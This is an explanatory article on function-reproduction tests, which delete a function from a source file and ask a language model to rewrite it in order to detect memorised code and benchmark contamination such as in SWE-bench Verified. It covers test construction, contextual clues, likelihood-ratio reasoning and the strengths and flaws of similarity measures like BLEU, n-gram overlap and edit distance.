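# Function-reproduction tests for memorised code in language models

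## What is a function-reproduction test, and what problem does it address?

A function-reproduction test checks whether a language model has memorised a particular piece of software. The tester deletes a function (a named block of code that does one job) from a source file, gives the model the rest of the file, and asks it to write the missing function. The tester measures how closely the result matches the original and treats a close match as a sign that the model saw the code in training.

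An invented example in Python shows the idea. The file belongs to a shop's billing program, and the function `with_tax` has gone:

```python
RATES = {"book": 0.05, "wine": 0.20}

# (missing function)

def total(basket):
    return sum(with_tax(item) for item in basket)
```

A model fills the gap with:

```python
def with_tax(item):
    rate = RATES.get(item.kind, 0.1375)
    return round(item.price * (1 + rate), 2)
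```

The original was:

```python
def with_tax(item):
    rate = RATES.get(item.kind, 0.1375)
    return round((1 + rate) * item.price, 2)
```

Most of this agreement is weak evidence of memorisation. The code below the gap gives the function's name and the table above it holds the tax rates, so any programmer would look up a rate and multiply. But 0.1375, the rate for goods missing from the table, can't be inferred from the rest of the file, so a model that writes it has very probably seen this file or a copy.

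Language models come to hold such details because they are trained to predict each token of a text from the ones before it. Tokens are the chunks, a few characters each, in which models read and write. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the perfect solution to this task would be to memorise what follows every opening in the training set. Real models memorise far less than that and mostly learn general patterns, but they do retain some passages whole. Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 stretches of training text, word for word, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Memorisation here means a model's ability to reproduce particular training text, or its particular logic, because it was trained on that text.

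Coding models are trained largely on public text. Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Trained Without My Consent*, name two main sources: Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and GitHub, where programmers publish repositories. A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. The best-known tests of coding models draw on the same repositories.

### From a fixed bug to a scored task

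When users of a project find a bug or want a feature, they file an issue, which is a report in ordinary language. A developer may answer with a pull request, which proposes changes to the code, and the maintainers merge it if they approve. The changes make up a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the article in which the company gave up the benchmark, reprints a short patch from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, the login code queried the database even when there was no username. The patch adds two lines that make the function return early if the username or password is missing.

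In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues turned such records into tasks for language models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether the code works. They then ran those tests before and after each fix and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each, a model receives the issue and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch. The repositories average 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix, known as the gold patch, changes about 33 lines.

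The model's patch counts only if it passes two groups of tests, both hidden from the model. The first group failed because of the bug, and the second passed before the patch. In one task from SymPy, an algebra library, a function called `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the hidden test checks that it now returns the right expression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this example and presents a cleaner subset of the benchmark. To create the subset, 93 developers screened 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks for vague issues and unfair tests, with three developers reviewing each task, and OpenAI kept 500. SWE-bench Verified became a standard benchmark for coding models.

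A model's patch succeeds if it passes the tests, even if it looks nothing like the gold patch. This is sensible because most bugs have several good fixes, but it also means that a patch recalled from memory scores the same as one worked out from the issue. The gold patches are public. Each is in its project's history, and every later version of the file contains it. A model whose training data includes either may have seen the solution. When a benchmark's problems or solutions appear in the training data, researchers call this contamination.

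Jimenez and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing tasks from before and after the start of 2023, and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, given the right files, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. That was reassuring in 2023, but there were few successes that recall could have explained. By February 2026 the best score on the Verified set had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI. A model could reach that score because it can repair almost any Python project or because it has read many of these particular repairs, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

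Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, used function reproduction to investigate the difference. From each file that a gold patch alters, they removed every function the patch changes. The model received only the surrounding context, meaning the issue, the rest of the file (including neighbouring comments), and the name and location of each missing function. In their sample prompt, a numbered comment marks the place of `get_tags`, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The model had one attempt and could not look at the rest of the repository. Liang and colleagues scored its answer by counting the token sequences it shared with the repaired function, the version after the human fix. The overlap was much higher on SWE-bench Verified than on comparable tasks, and that finding started the debate.

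### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When a model reproduces a function closely, it is easy to confuse several distinct claims: that the code was in the training data, that the model can reproduce it, that the model is familiar with the repository, and that the model could have written such code unaided. In practice, some of these can be true while others are false.

Code can be in the training data without the model being able to reproduce it. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues prompted four open models with the openings of functions known to be in their training data. They counted a function as memorised only if a control model, as similar as possible but without that part of the training, failed to reproduce it. Under this rule, the models reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word. A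 failed reproduction is therefore poor evidence that a model never saw the code. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) similarly notes that, for novels, any one way of prompting covers only part of what a model might produce, so such tests under-count memorised text.

Models can also complete a text exactly when their training data contained no exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected sequences of 50 tokens that the models could complete exactly. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of them, because near-duplicates and shorter fragments remained in the data and some sequences, such as counting, were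 predictable. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Programmers often copy code between projects, so whether a function "was in the training data" can depend on how exact a copy has to be. This complicates membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.

A model may have been trained on many versions of a project without having seen a particular fix. It will then use the project's helper functions and follow its naming conventions, which alone will make its rewrite look more like the original. Liang and colleagues call this repository-bias memorisation and distinguish it from instance-specific memorisation, the recall of one benchmark task's solution. "Repository familiarity" is a better name for general knowledge of a codebase's names, layout and conventions. Programmers gain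 the same knowledge by working on a project for a year, and nobody considers it cheating. But it does inflate a benchmark score if readers expect the model to do equally well on an unfamiliar codebase.

A model may also reproduce code because it is good at programming, without having memorised it. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which the best continuation of `range(10` is a closing bracket. A model that supplies the bracket may have memorised that line or may just be good at Python, and the output is the same either way. Longer functions leave more room for arbitrary choices, like the 0.1375 above, but many real functions are mostly routine.

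The purpose of the test determines which of these claims matters. The owner of licensed code wants to know whether a developer trained a model on it and whether the model will reproduce it for other people. A company choosing a coding assistant for its private software wants to know how well the assistant can program without relying on memorised code, since recall of Django's bug fixes would help it very little.

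### Training on gaps

Competence at this particular exercise has a specific source. Ordinary next-token prediction runs from left to right, which is awkward for a gap with code on both sides. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved the problem by rearranging the training documents. One of their examples is a function called `unique`, whose description promises the sorted unique elements of a list and whose working line is `return sorted(list(set(l)))`. Cut a piece out of such a function, and the text before the cut is the prefix, the text after it the suffix, and the piece itself the middle. The training document then runs in a new order:

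1. a marker that opens the prefix, then the prefix;
2. a marker that opens the suffix, then the suffix;
3. a marker that opens the middle, then the middle, and a marker for the end of the text.

In this method, called fill-in-the-middle, the model still predicts one token after another, but both sides of the gap are already in its context when it reaches the middle. A code editor sends the trained model everything up to the marker for the middle, and the model generates text until it produces the end marker, which signals that the new text joins up with the suffix. Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without fill-in-the-middle. Rearranging half of the documents, at randomly chosen cuts, did not measurably harm the models' ordinary left-to-right ability.

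The method had a benefit and no drawback, so developers had good reason to adopt it, and it remains in use. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model built partly for code completion in editors, describes rearranging 50% of all documents in the first phase of training, 10% in the second, and 50% of the source-code files in the third. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) describes training on something very close to the test: a Python file in which a placeholder replaces the body of one function. The model learns to produce reasoning and then the missing body, both generated beforehand by Google's Gemini. The function's real body is used to filter out bad examples, but never as the training target.

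A model can thus have a lot of practice at restoring deleted functions without having practised on the one being tested. Liang and colleagues' prompt uses a comment in the gap and plain English instructions instead of the special markers, but it requires the same skill, so some of what looks like recall will come from that practice.

### Where the test comes from

The oldest test related to function reproduction gives a model the opening of a training text and checks whether the model continues the text correctly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) defined a string as extractable if it follows some opening in the training data and the model produces it when given that opening, always choosing the most probable next token. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with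 those digits, the number is extractable. In their experiments, the model had to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly, or about 127 characters.

Two of their results are directly relevant to code. First, models completed more sequences when given longer openings. On a sample weighted towards text that recurs in the training data, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. Second, a model can complete some text without having memorised it. GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly runs of numbers and stock phrases, while a model of similar size that had trained on them completed 40%. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), which varies the text before the opening, notes that completion from an opening is still the common way to measure memorisation.

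The idea of removing text from the middle of a passage and having the model supply it comes from work on novels. In the name cloze test from *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023), the model guesses a masked character's name in a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contains no other names. GPT-4 got 98% of the names right in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% in the first *Harry Potter* book, but only about 2% across a group of English-language novels from outside the United States and Britain. *OWL* (2025) found a similar difference between famous and obscure books in later models. Majdinasab and colleagues applied masking to source code, hiding variable names, comments and other small elements. The function-reproduction test masks a whole function.

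Masking a whole function makes the test less persuasive than the name cloze in one respect, because the rest of the source file contains clues to the missing code. For the name cloze, Chang and colleagues could choose passages without such clues, and one of them scored zero when attempting the task from the passages alone. In a source file, the code that calls the missing function shows its inputs and often its required output, and the imports at the top list the tools it could use. A good programmer who had never seen the file would get part of the function right, sometimes most of it.

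## How is a test built, and what does the surrounding file give away?

The tester chooses which functions to delete, what to leave visible and how to ask for the missing code. These choices affect how much of a function a programmer could guess. Many choices that make a function easier for the model to recall also make it easier to guess.

### Building the test

The tester first chooses which functions to use. Much real code is unsuitable because it is very short or follows a common pattern. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the passages a small model could complete word for word. To avoid such code, Meeus and colleagues took only functions with bodies of 10 to 50 lines. They then had a language model pick out those with logic the owner would expect to keep confidential, such as a pricing formula or a fraud rule,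 and reject textbook algorithms and coursework. Only 7% to 10% of the functions passed. This selection makes a match more informative, but the resulting rate applies only to the selected functions.

The tester then deletes part of the function. A Python function starts with a signature, which gives its name and parameters. This is often followed by a docstring, which describes what the function does in words, and then by the body. If the tester deletes only the body, the docstring remains and the task becomes an ordinary programming exercise. Meeus and colleagues kept the signature but deleted the docstring. Liang and colleagues deleted all three parts but left the function's name in the prompt as a hint.

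The tester must also decide whether to show the text on both sides of the gap. Meeus and colleagues showed up to 250 tokens before the function and nothing after it, while Liang and colleagues showed the file on both sides. The code after a gap often calls the missing function, which makes the function easier to guess. But hiding that code may also weaken recall, since Carlini and colleagues found that models complete more of their training text when given longer openings.

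Code editors often collect definitions from other files in a project before they ask a model for a completion. *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (2025) explains that they do this so the model can use the project's actual definitions. In a memorisation test, each extra definition is another clue to the missing function. Tools and internet access also have to be off, because a perfect match isn't evidence of memorisation if the model could have copied the original. A model that can search the web may find the original on GitHub, and one that can run commands may find it on the machine, because installing a Python library usually copies its source code there.

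The right prompt depends on the type of model. A base model has only learned to continue text, and if its training included fill-in-the-middle, it accepts special markers for the code before and after a gap. A chat model is further trained to follow instructions, and its fixed message format conflicts with those markers, so the tester has to describe the gap in plain English. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Completion to Editing*, measured the effect of this change on CrossCodeEval, a code-completion benchmark. The base version of DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, filled 61.9% of the gaps exactly. The chat version filled 39.0% with the best of three English prompts, and 56.1% when it had to copy out the lines around the gap and then write their replacement. The chat model and the gaps were the same, so the 17-point difference came from the format of the request. Claude 4 Sonnet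 gained only about 3 points from the same change. A chat model's low score may therefore be due to the prompt, which can also make a comparison between two models misleading.

The tester also chooses how the model picks its tokens. In greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token. The output is then the same every time, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes, so the tester needs only one answer. In random sampling, the model draws each token according to its probability, so answers vary.

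Greedy decoding can miss text that a model has memorised. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example in which a model correctly continued a training passage for 36 tokens. The true next token was then only its second choice. Greedy decoding took the first choice and never returned to the original, but random sampling reproduced all 50 tokens with a probability of 16.2%. If one random answer matches with probability q, then n independent answers include at least one match with probability

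1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 16.2%, a single answer fails to match about five times out of six, and the tester needs 14 answers for a 90% chance of at least one match. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate q without sampling, by multiplying together the probability of each token in the original given the tokens before it.

Finally, the tester has to extract the function from the model's answer, which may also contain explanations or repeat neighbouring code. Meeus and colleagues capped the output at 500 tokens and used the first part that formed a valid function. If the extraction takes in too much, code copied from the prompt can inflate the score. If the answer hits the length limit, a function the model was reproducing correctly will look like a failure.

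### Clues in the file

Deleting a function leaves many traces of it in the surrounding context:

- **Its name.** A function called `sort_by_price` has little freedom in what it does.
- **Its callers.** They show the order of the inputs and what the program does with the result.
- **Related methods.** If `from_json` is still there, `to_json` probably does the reverse. When a class overrides a method (replaces one that it inherits), the inherited version shows the parameters and often much of the logic.
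- **Imports and constants without a use.** If a file imports a hashing tool and nothing left in the file uses it, the missing function probably did.
- **Error messages.** Code that catches an error may check for its exact wording, and similar errors nearby show the style.
- **Near-duplicates.** `read_tsv` may differ from `read_csv` by one character.
- **The task description.** It may describe the fix or even contain the code.

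Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Code Completion*, measured how much several such clues help. They hid one or two statements in Java methods and trained versions of a small model to restore them, each given different clues. For example, a model given only the rest of the method wrongly predicted a call to `treeState.getMap`, while one also given the signatures of the method's callers and callees correctly predicted `treeState.state`. Across the test set, those signatures raised exact matches from 30.58% to 32.46%. Adding the other signatures in the class and the most similar method from the training data raised them to 33.88%.

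These gains are modest, but the experiment probably understates how much a whole file would help. The models had room for only 1,024 tokens and saw signatures instead of full methods. The researchers also left out the signature of any method called in the hidden statements. The starting figure matters more here, because the model restored almost a third of the hidden code exactly with no extra clues and with duplicates removed from the data. One or two statements are much easier to restore than a whole function, but the result shows that an exact match on a short stretch of code is weak evidence of recall.

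Task descriptions can reveal even more. The Django login issue is titled "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None", which describes most of the fix. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan and colleagues (2024) read the issue reports for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 37 with the solution in the issue or in the discussion below it. They also analysed 251 patches by an agent built on GPT-4 and found the complete solution in the issue description for 32.67% of them, according to the summary in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026). A model that reproduces the fix in these cases may have copied it from the prompt.

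### Two deleted functions

An invented file from a public library's lending program shows how much the clues can differ between functions. Two functions are missing:

```python
from datetime import timedelta

LOAN_DAYS = {"book": 21, "film": 7}

class LoanError(Exception):
    pass

# (missing function: due_date)

# (missing function: check_card)

def lend(item, card, today):
    check_card(card, today)
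    item.due = due_date(item.kind, today)

def renew(item, card, today):
    if item.reserved:
        raise LoanError("Renewal refused: item is reserved")
    check_card(card, today)
    item.due = due_date(item.kind, item.due)
```

The originals were:

```python
def due_date(kind, start):
    return start + timedelta(days=LOAN_DAYS[kind])

def check_card(card, today):
    if card.fines > 7.35:
        raise LoanError("Loan refused: the till is hungry")
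    if card.expires < today:
        raise LoanError("Loan refused: card is asleep")
```

The callers almost determine `due_date`. They pass it a kind of item and a date, and store the result as the day the item is due. Nothing else in the file uses the table of loan periods or `timedelta`, which Python uses to add days to a date. A programmer has to look up the number of days and add it to the date, and there is one obvious way to write that. Only the parameter names are uncertain, and `kind` is easy to guess from `item.kind`.

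The file gives far fewer clues about `check_card`. Both callers ignore its result, so it must work by raising an error, and the message in `renew` suggests that its own messages begin with "Loan refused". The date among its inputs suggests a check for expired cards. A sensible guess would be a single check with the message "Loan refused: card has expired", which would work but look little like the original. The surrounding file doesn't mention fines or the limit of 7.35, or require the program to check fines before the expiry date, and nobody could infer the phrase "the till is hungry" from knowing how libraries work.

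If a model reproduces both functions, only `check_card` is good evidence of recall. Even then, the tester should search the rest of the project. If the help pages mention a limit of 7.35, the model may have learned the number there, and it may know the names `card.fines` and `card.expires` from other files, so its answer could reflect repository familiarity.

Real code contains such arbitrary details too. One function in Meeus and colleagues' study held fixed values for particular cities, and the model trained on it reproduced the same logic when given the function's signature and the preceding code. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a two-line comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so programming skill alone can't produce their exact wording. Another model wrote the prompts in that audit, so OpenAI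 had a judge model check that they hadn't revealed too much.

### Reading a match as a likelihood ratio

The difference between the two functions can be put as a likelihood ratio:

P(match | seen) / P(match | not seen)

The top is the probability of a match if the model saw the function in training, and the bottom is the probability if it didn't. "Seen" has to include close copies, because Liu and colleagues showed that models can complete text from near-duplicates alone. The tester also needs a prior, the probability that the model saw the function, as judged before the test. With the prior expressed as odds, the calculation is a single multiplication:

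odds after the match = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a capable model would write `due_date` correctly 80% of the time without having seen it and 84% of the time if it had. For `check_card`, a match requires the limit, the order of the checks and both messages. A model that saw it might reproduce all that 10% of the time, since models retain little of what they read. For a model that didn't see it, one chance in 10,000 is generous. These numbers are invented, but they give a sense of scale:

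| Function | Chance of a match if seen | Chance if not seen | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "seen" after a match | After a failed match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `due_date` | 84% | 80% | 1.05 | 21% | 17% |
| `check_card` | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 99.6% | 18% |

The model is far more likely to reproduce `due_date` than `check_card`, but a match on `due_date` only raises the probability from 20% to 21%. A match on `check_card` raises it to close to 100%.

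The result depends heavily on the chance of a match without exposure, which is the hardest number to estimate. If that chance were really 1% for `check_card`, perhaps because the limit and the jokes appear elsewhere in the project, the ratio would fall to 10 and the probability after a match to 71%. The number of attempts also matters, because a tester who tries 10,000 functions like `check_card` on a model that saw none of them should still expect about one match.

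Meeus and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model with an earlier snapshot of itself, taken before it trained on a particular collection of code. The later model produced near-verbatim matches for 1.6% of the Python functions in that collection, and the snapshot for 1.2%. A match for a function picked at random from the collection therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, even though the researchers had filtered for meaningful logic. They suggest that the snapshot had already trained on nearly identical code, or that the matching code was predictable from context. The ratio is an average, and could be far higher for a function full of arbitrary choices.

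Hayes and colleagues found a much larger gap with emails. They calculated the share of emails that a model would be at least 90% likely to reproduce within 500,000 attempts each. The share was 4.4% for emails from its training data and 0.3% for emails it had never seen, a ratio of about 15. The unseen emails came from a different collection, so the comparison isn't exact. But ordinary prose has fewer fixed patterns than code, so it makes sense that lucky matches are rarer.

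### What a failed match implies

In the table, a failed match on `check_card` lowers the probability that the model saw the function from 20% to only 18%. Most models that saw the function would also fail, so a failure is weak evidence that the model didn't see it.

Allowing more attempts reproduces more training text, but the gain can level off early. Hayes and colleagues tested a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 emails from its own training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of them. With random sampling and no limit on attempts, the figure levelled off at 9.04%, so more than 90% of the emails could not be reproduced with that sampling method.

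A model may also have memorised a function in a form that the test doesn't recognise. When the model in Meeus and colleagues' study reproduced the city values, it arranged the code so differently that a text comparison missed the match. Or the model may have memorised the function from before a bug fix, while the tester compares its answer with the fixed version.

An easy function like `due_date` can help show whether the prompt is at fault. It reveals almost nothing about recall, but a capable model should get it right. If the model fails on several such functions, the tester should suspect the prompt, the length limit or the extraction step before concluding anything about memory.

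Failures across a whole repository can be evidence that a model did not train on it, provided the tester knows how often the model reproduces code it has seen. Suppose a tester tries 500 functions from one project and finds no near-verbatim match. If the functions are independent and the reproduction rate is 1.0%, the top of Meeus and colleagues' range, a model trained on the project would produce no match only 0.7% of the time. At 0.3%, the bottom of the range, this would happen 22% of the time, and the tester could not rule out that the project was in the training data.

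## How is the rewritten function compared with the original?

After the model writes its function, the tester scores how similar it is to the original. Most studies compare the two as text, but they use different measures, and the choice of measure can change which of two answers looks more like a copy.

A short invented function shows how. It belongs to the library's lending program and charges 35 pence for each day a book is late, up to a limit of 735 pence:

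```python
def late_fee(days):
    fee = 0
    for day in range(days):
        fee += 35
    return min(fee, 735)
```

Suppose three models rewrite it. The first produces an identical copy. The second produces a copy with different variable names:

```python
def late_fee(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(n):
        total += 35
    return min(total, 735)
```

The third multiplies instead of looping:

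```python
def late_fee(days):
    return min(days * 35, 735)
```

All three return the same fee as the original for any whole number of days from zero up.

### The measures

The tester first splits each version into tokens, which needn't be the ones the model uses. Here every name, number, operator and punctuation mark is one token, and spaces and line breaks don't count, so the original has 27 tokens.

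Exact match is the strictest measure. *CodeEditor* (Li et al., 2022) defines it as having the same token sequence as the human-written code. Only the first rewrite passes.

The next measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Liang and colleagues scored function reproduction by 5-gram overlap:

5-gram overlap = matching 5-grams in the output / all 5-grams in the output

A repeated sequence counts as a match no more often than it occurs in the original. *BLEU*, a 2002 paper on scoring machine translation by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, shows why this limit is needed. In its example, the machine's output is the word "the" seven times, and the correct translation is "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the output occurs in the correct translation, but "the" occurs there only twice, so the output scores 2/7 instead of 7/7.

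The renamed copy of `late_fee` has 23 runs of five tokens (5-grams). Only one of them, `+= 35 return min (`, also appears in the original, because every other one includes a renamed variable. The overlap is therefore 1/23, or 4%.

12-gram containment is the same calculation with longer sequences. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, use it to compare whole generated codebases with the public repositories behind their tasks. If G is the collection of 12-grams in the generated code and R the collection in the original, both with repeats included, then

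containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

where the bars mean "number of items in" and ∩ means "shared by both". A match of twelve tokens is much harder to produce by chance than a match of five, but small edits do more damage. If a model changes one token in the middle of `late_fee`, it spoils 5 of the 23 5-grams and 12 of the 16 12-grams. Overlap falls to 78% and containment to 25%.

BLEU, the measure that Papineni and colleagues introduced, combines several lengths of sequence. Let p₁ be the share of single tokens in the output that match, p₂ the share of 2-grams, and so on, with the same limit on repeats. Then

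BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the original, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the original and c the length of the output. BLEU doesn't check where in the text a sequence occurs. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* points out that an output with its parts in a different order can therefore still score well.

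Edit distance does take order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A lower value means a closer match. The renamed copy needs six substitutions. Meeus and colleagues divide the distance by the length of the original so that they can compare functions of different lengths, and Pappu and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer text for the same reason.

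Jaccard similarity treats each version as a set and divides what the two sets share by everything that occurs in either:

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Broder used this formula in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* to find near-duplicates among 30 million web documents. The sets can contain tokens, n-grams or lines. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, strips whitespace and then compares the sets of lines that two patches add.

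| Measure | Copy | Renamed copy | Different algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | yes | no | no |
| 5-gram overlap | 100% | 4% | 18% |
| 12-gram containment | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| BLEU | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Edit distance / original length (lower is closer) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Jaccard similarity of tokens | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Jaccard similarity of lines | 1.00 | 0 | 0.17 |

The 5-gram overlap with the original is four times as high for the different algorithm as for the renamed copy. Both of the different algorithm's matching 5-grams are in the first line, `def late_fee(days):`, which a model could largely predict from the function's name and the code that calls it. The line-based Jaccard score also wrongly ranks the different algorithm as closer to the original, because the renamed copy has a new variable in every line. Edit distance and the token-based Jaccard score rank the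 renamed copy as closer, as a human reader would.

All of the measures give an arbitrary detail, such as the limit of 735, the same weight as a comma.

### Short and padded answers

5-gram overlap and 12-gram containment divide by the length of the output. They measure how much of the output is in the original, so a model can score well by writing very little. Papineni and colleagues added the penalty B to deal with such cases. Their example is a translation that consists only of the words "of the". All its 1-grams and 2-grams match because the phrase occurs in a reference translation.

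Two more answers to the `late_fee` task show how much length can change each score. One model writes the first line and stops. Another copies the function perfectly, then adds a comment of 27 distinct tokens, none of which appear in the original.

| Measure | Divides by | First line only | Copy plus comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram overlap | output | 100% | 46% |
| 12-gram containment | output | too short to score | 37% |
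| BLEU | output, with a penalty for short answers | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Edit distance (lower is closer) | original | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Edit distance (lower is closer) | longer text | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard similarity of tokens | tokens in either | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The 5-gram overlap is perfect for the model that wrote one line, but less than half for the model that reproduced the whole function and added padding. Edit distance divided by the original's length gives a sensible score for the short answer, but it gives the padded copy a distance of 1.00, the same as an answer of the right length with every token wrong. More padding would raise the distance above 1.

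Pappu and colleagues solve the padding problem by sliding a window as long as the original along the output. They measure the edit distance between the window and the original at each position and keep the smallest result, so the padded copy has a distance of zero. 5-gram overlap does not correct for output length in either direction, so a difference between two models' scores may partly reflect how much each one tends to write.

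### Idioms and formatting

Common idioms can produce a match without recall. Many Python scripts end with a block that begins `if __name__ == "__main__":`, which tells Python to run the block only when someone starts the file directly. That line is five tokens long, so two programmers who follow the convention independently will share a 5-gram. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) measured how closely a model's continuations matched the last part of its training data. It found some of the highest similarity in code, and attributes this to the constrained, repetitive way programs are written.

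One remedy is CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU that removes n-grams that are frequent across a large body of code and scores what remains. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, tested it on pairs of Java programs, some plagiarised and some independent solutions to the same problem. They measured how often a plagiarised pair scored higher than an independent one, which would happen half the time by chance. On a set of programs from coding contests, it happened 76% of the time with ordinary n-gram matching and 94% with CrystalBLEU. If the tester draws the common n-grams from the same project as the deleted function, the score should also discount some of the model's familiarity with the repository, because the n-grams removed will include the project's own recurring patterns.

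The opposite error occurs when trivial changes hide recall. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was tested on a file from the web framework FastAPI. One expected five-token sequence was `__init__(self,`, which begins the method that sets up a new object. The model wrote the same code with a line break after the opening bracket. Python ignores line breaks inside brackets, so the code does the same thing, but the break changed the tokens and the sequence counted as a miss.

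A tester can avoid this error by removing such differences before the comparison. Broder assumes that a program first reduces each document to a standard form, so documents that differ only in formatting become the same sequence. Ebrahim and Joy removed comments, extra whitespace and import lines from their Java programs. This raised the success rate of ordinary n-gram matching from 91% to 97% for plagiarised copies with renamed variables, functions or classes.

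That success with renamed code is compatible with the 4% in the first table, because Ebrahim and Joy compared whole programs, often hundreds of tokens long, and asked only whether the copy scored higher than independent work. A copy can pass that test with a low score. Changes to the structure lowered the success rate much more. When the plagiarist had replaced loops and conditions with equivalent ones, ordinary n-gram matching succeeded only 64% of the time, even after the clean-up.

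A tester could also replace every variable name with the same placeholder. The renamed copy of `late_fee` would then match perfectly, but so would many unrelated loops. This replacement also removes the original names, which can be evidence of recall.

Cleaning up the text will not make the third rewrite match the original. In Meeus and colleagues' study, the rearranged city function had a BLEU score of only 0.26. To catch such cases, they ran the original and the rewrite on the same inputs and counted how often the results agreed. Any correct solution will pass this test, so agreement alone does not prove that the model memorised the code.

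### Cut-offs and baselines

To report what percentage of functions a model reproduced, the tester has to decide what score counts as a reproduction. Meeus and colleagues use a BLEU threshold of 0.75 for near-verbatim matches, which they apply to functions with bodies of up to 50 lines. The threshold comes from earlier work on passages of 50 tokens, and *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to 20 tokens.

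The same cut-off is stricter for shorter passages. If the errors are single, well-spaced wrong tokens, a 50-token passage can contain four and still score above 0.75, but a 20-token passage can contain only one. The cut-off is also arbitrary, because nothing about the model's memorisation changes at 0.75 or between four wrong tokens and five.

Other studies use different cut-offs. Pappu and colleagues require an edit distance of no more than a tenth of the length, a figure they took from an earlier Google report and found convincing on their own examples. Ding and colleagues count the tasks above 50% containment and also those above 75%, so that readers can see how much the cut-off affects the result. A cut-off chosen for one measure also can't be applied directly to another. In *SWE Atlas*, one model's successful patches had an average similarity to the human ones of 0.51 by Jaccard similarity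 and 0.68 by another standard text-comparison measure.

The right level also depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) excludes from a coding model's training data any example that shares even one 15-gram with a gold patch. That rule is sensible for cleaning data, since losing a few harmless examples does little damage, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a developer of training on someone's code. Meeus and colleagues write that there is "likely no single correct choice" for the limits in their own running test, and the same is true of those in textual tests.

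Even a well-chosen cut-off can't show how high a model would have scored if it hadn't seen the code. In Papineni and colleagues' tests, a human translator scored only 0.35 in BLEU against four other translations of the same news stories, so 0.75 would be remarkable for independent prose. Independent code can match much more closely. In Meeus and colleagues' study, the earlier snapshot of the model, which had not yet been trained on the collection in question, produced near-verbatim matches for 1.2% to 4.3% of functions, with the lowest rate in one Python set and the highest in Rust. A later model that matched 4% would therefore look suspicious on that Python set but ordinary in Rust.

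The baseline must also use the same measure. Ramos and colleagues report that models scored 47% to 48% on average on new repositories, but they measured "5-gram accuracy", not 5-gram overlap. They give the model the true text up to some point in a file, check whether its next five tokens are correct, and start again from the true text at another point. The model therefore never has to build on its earlier mistakes, which it must do when it writes a whole function.

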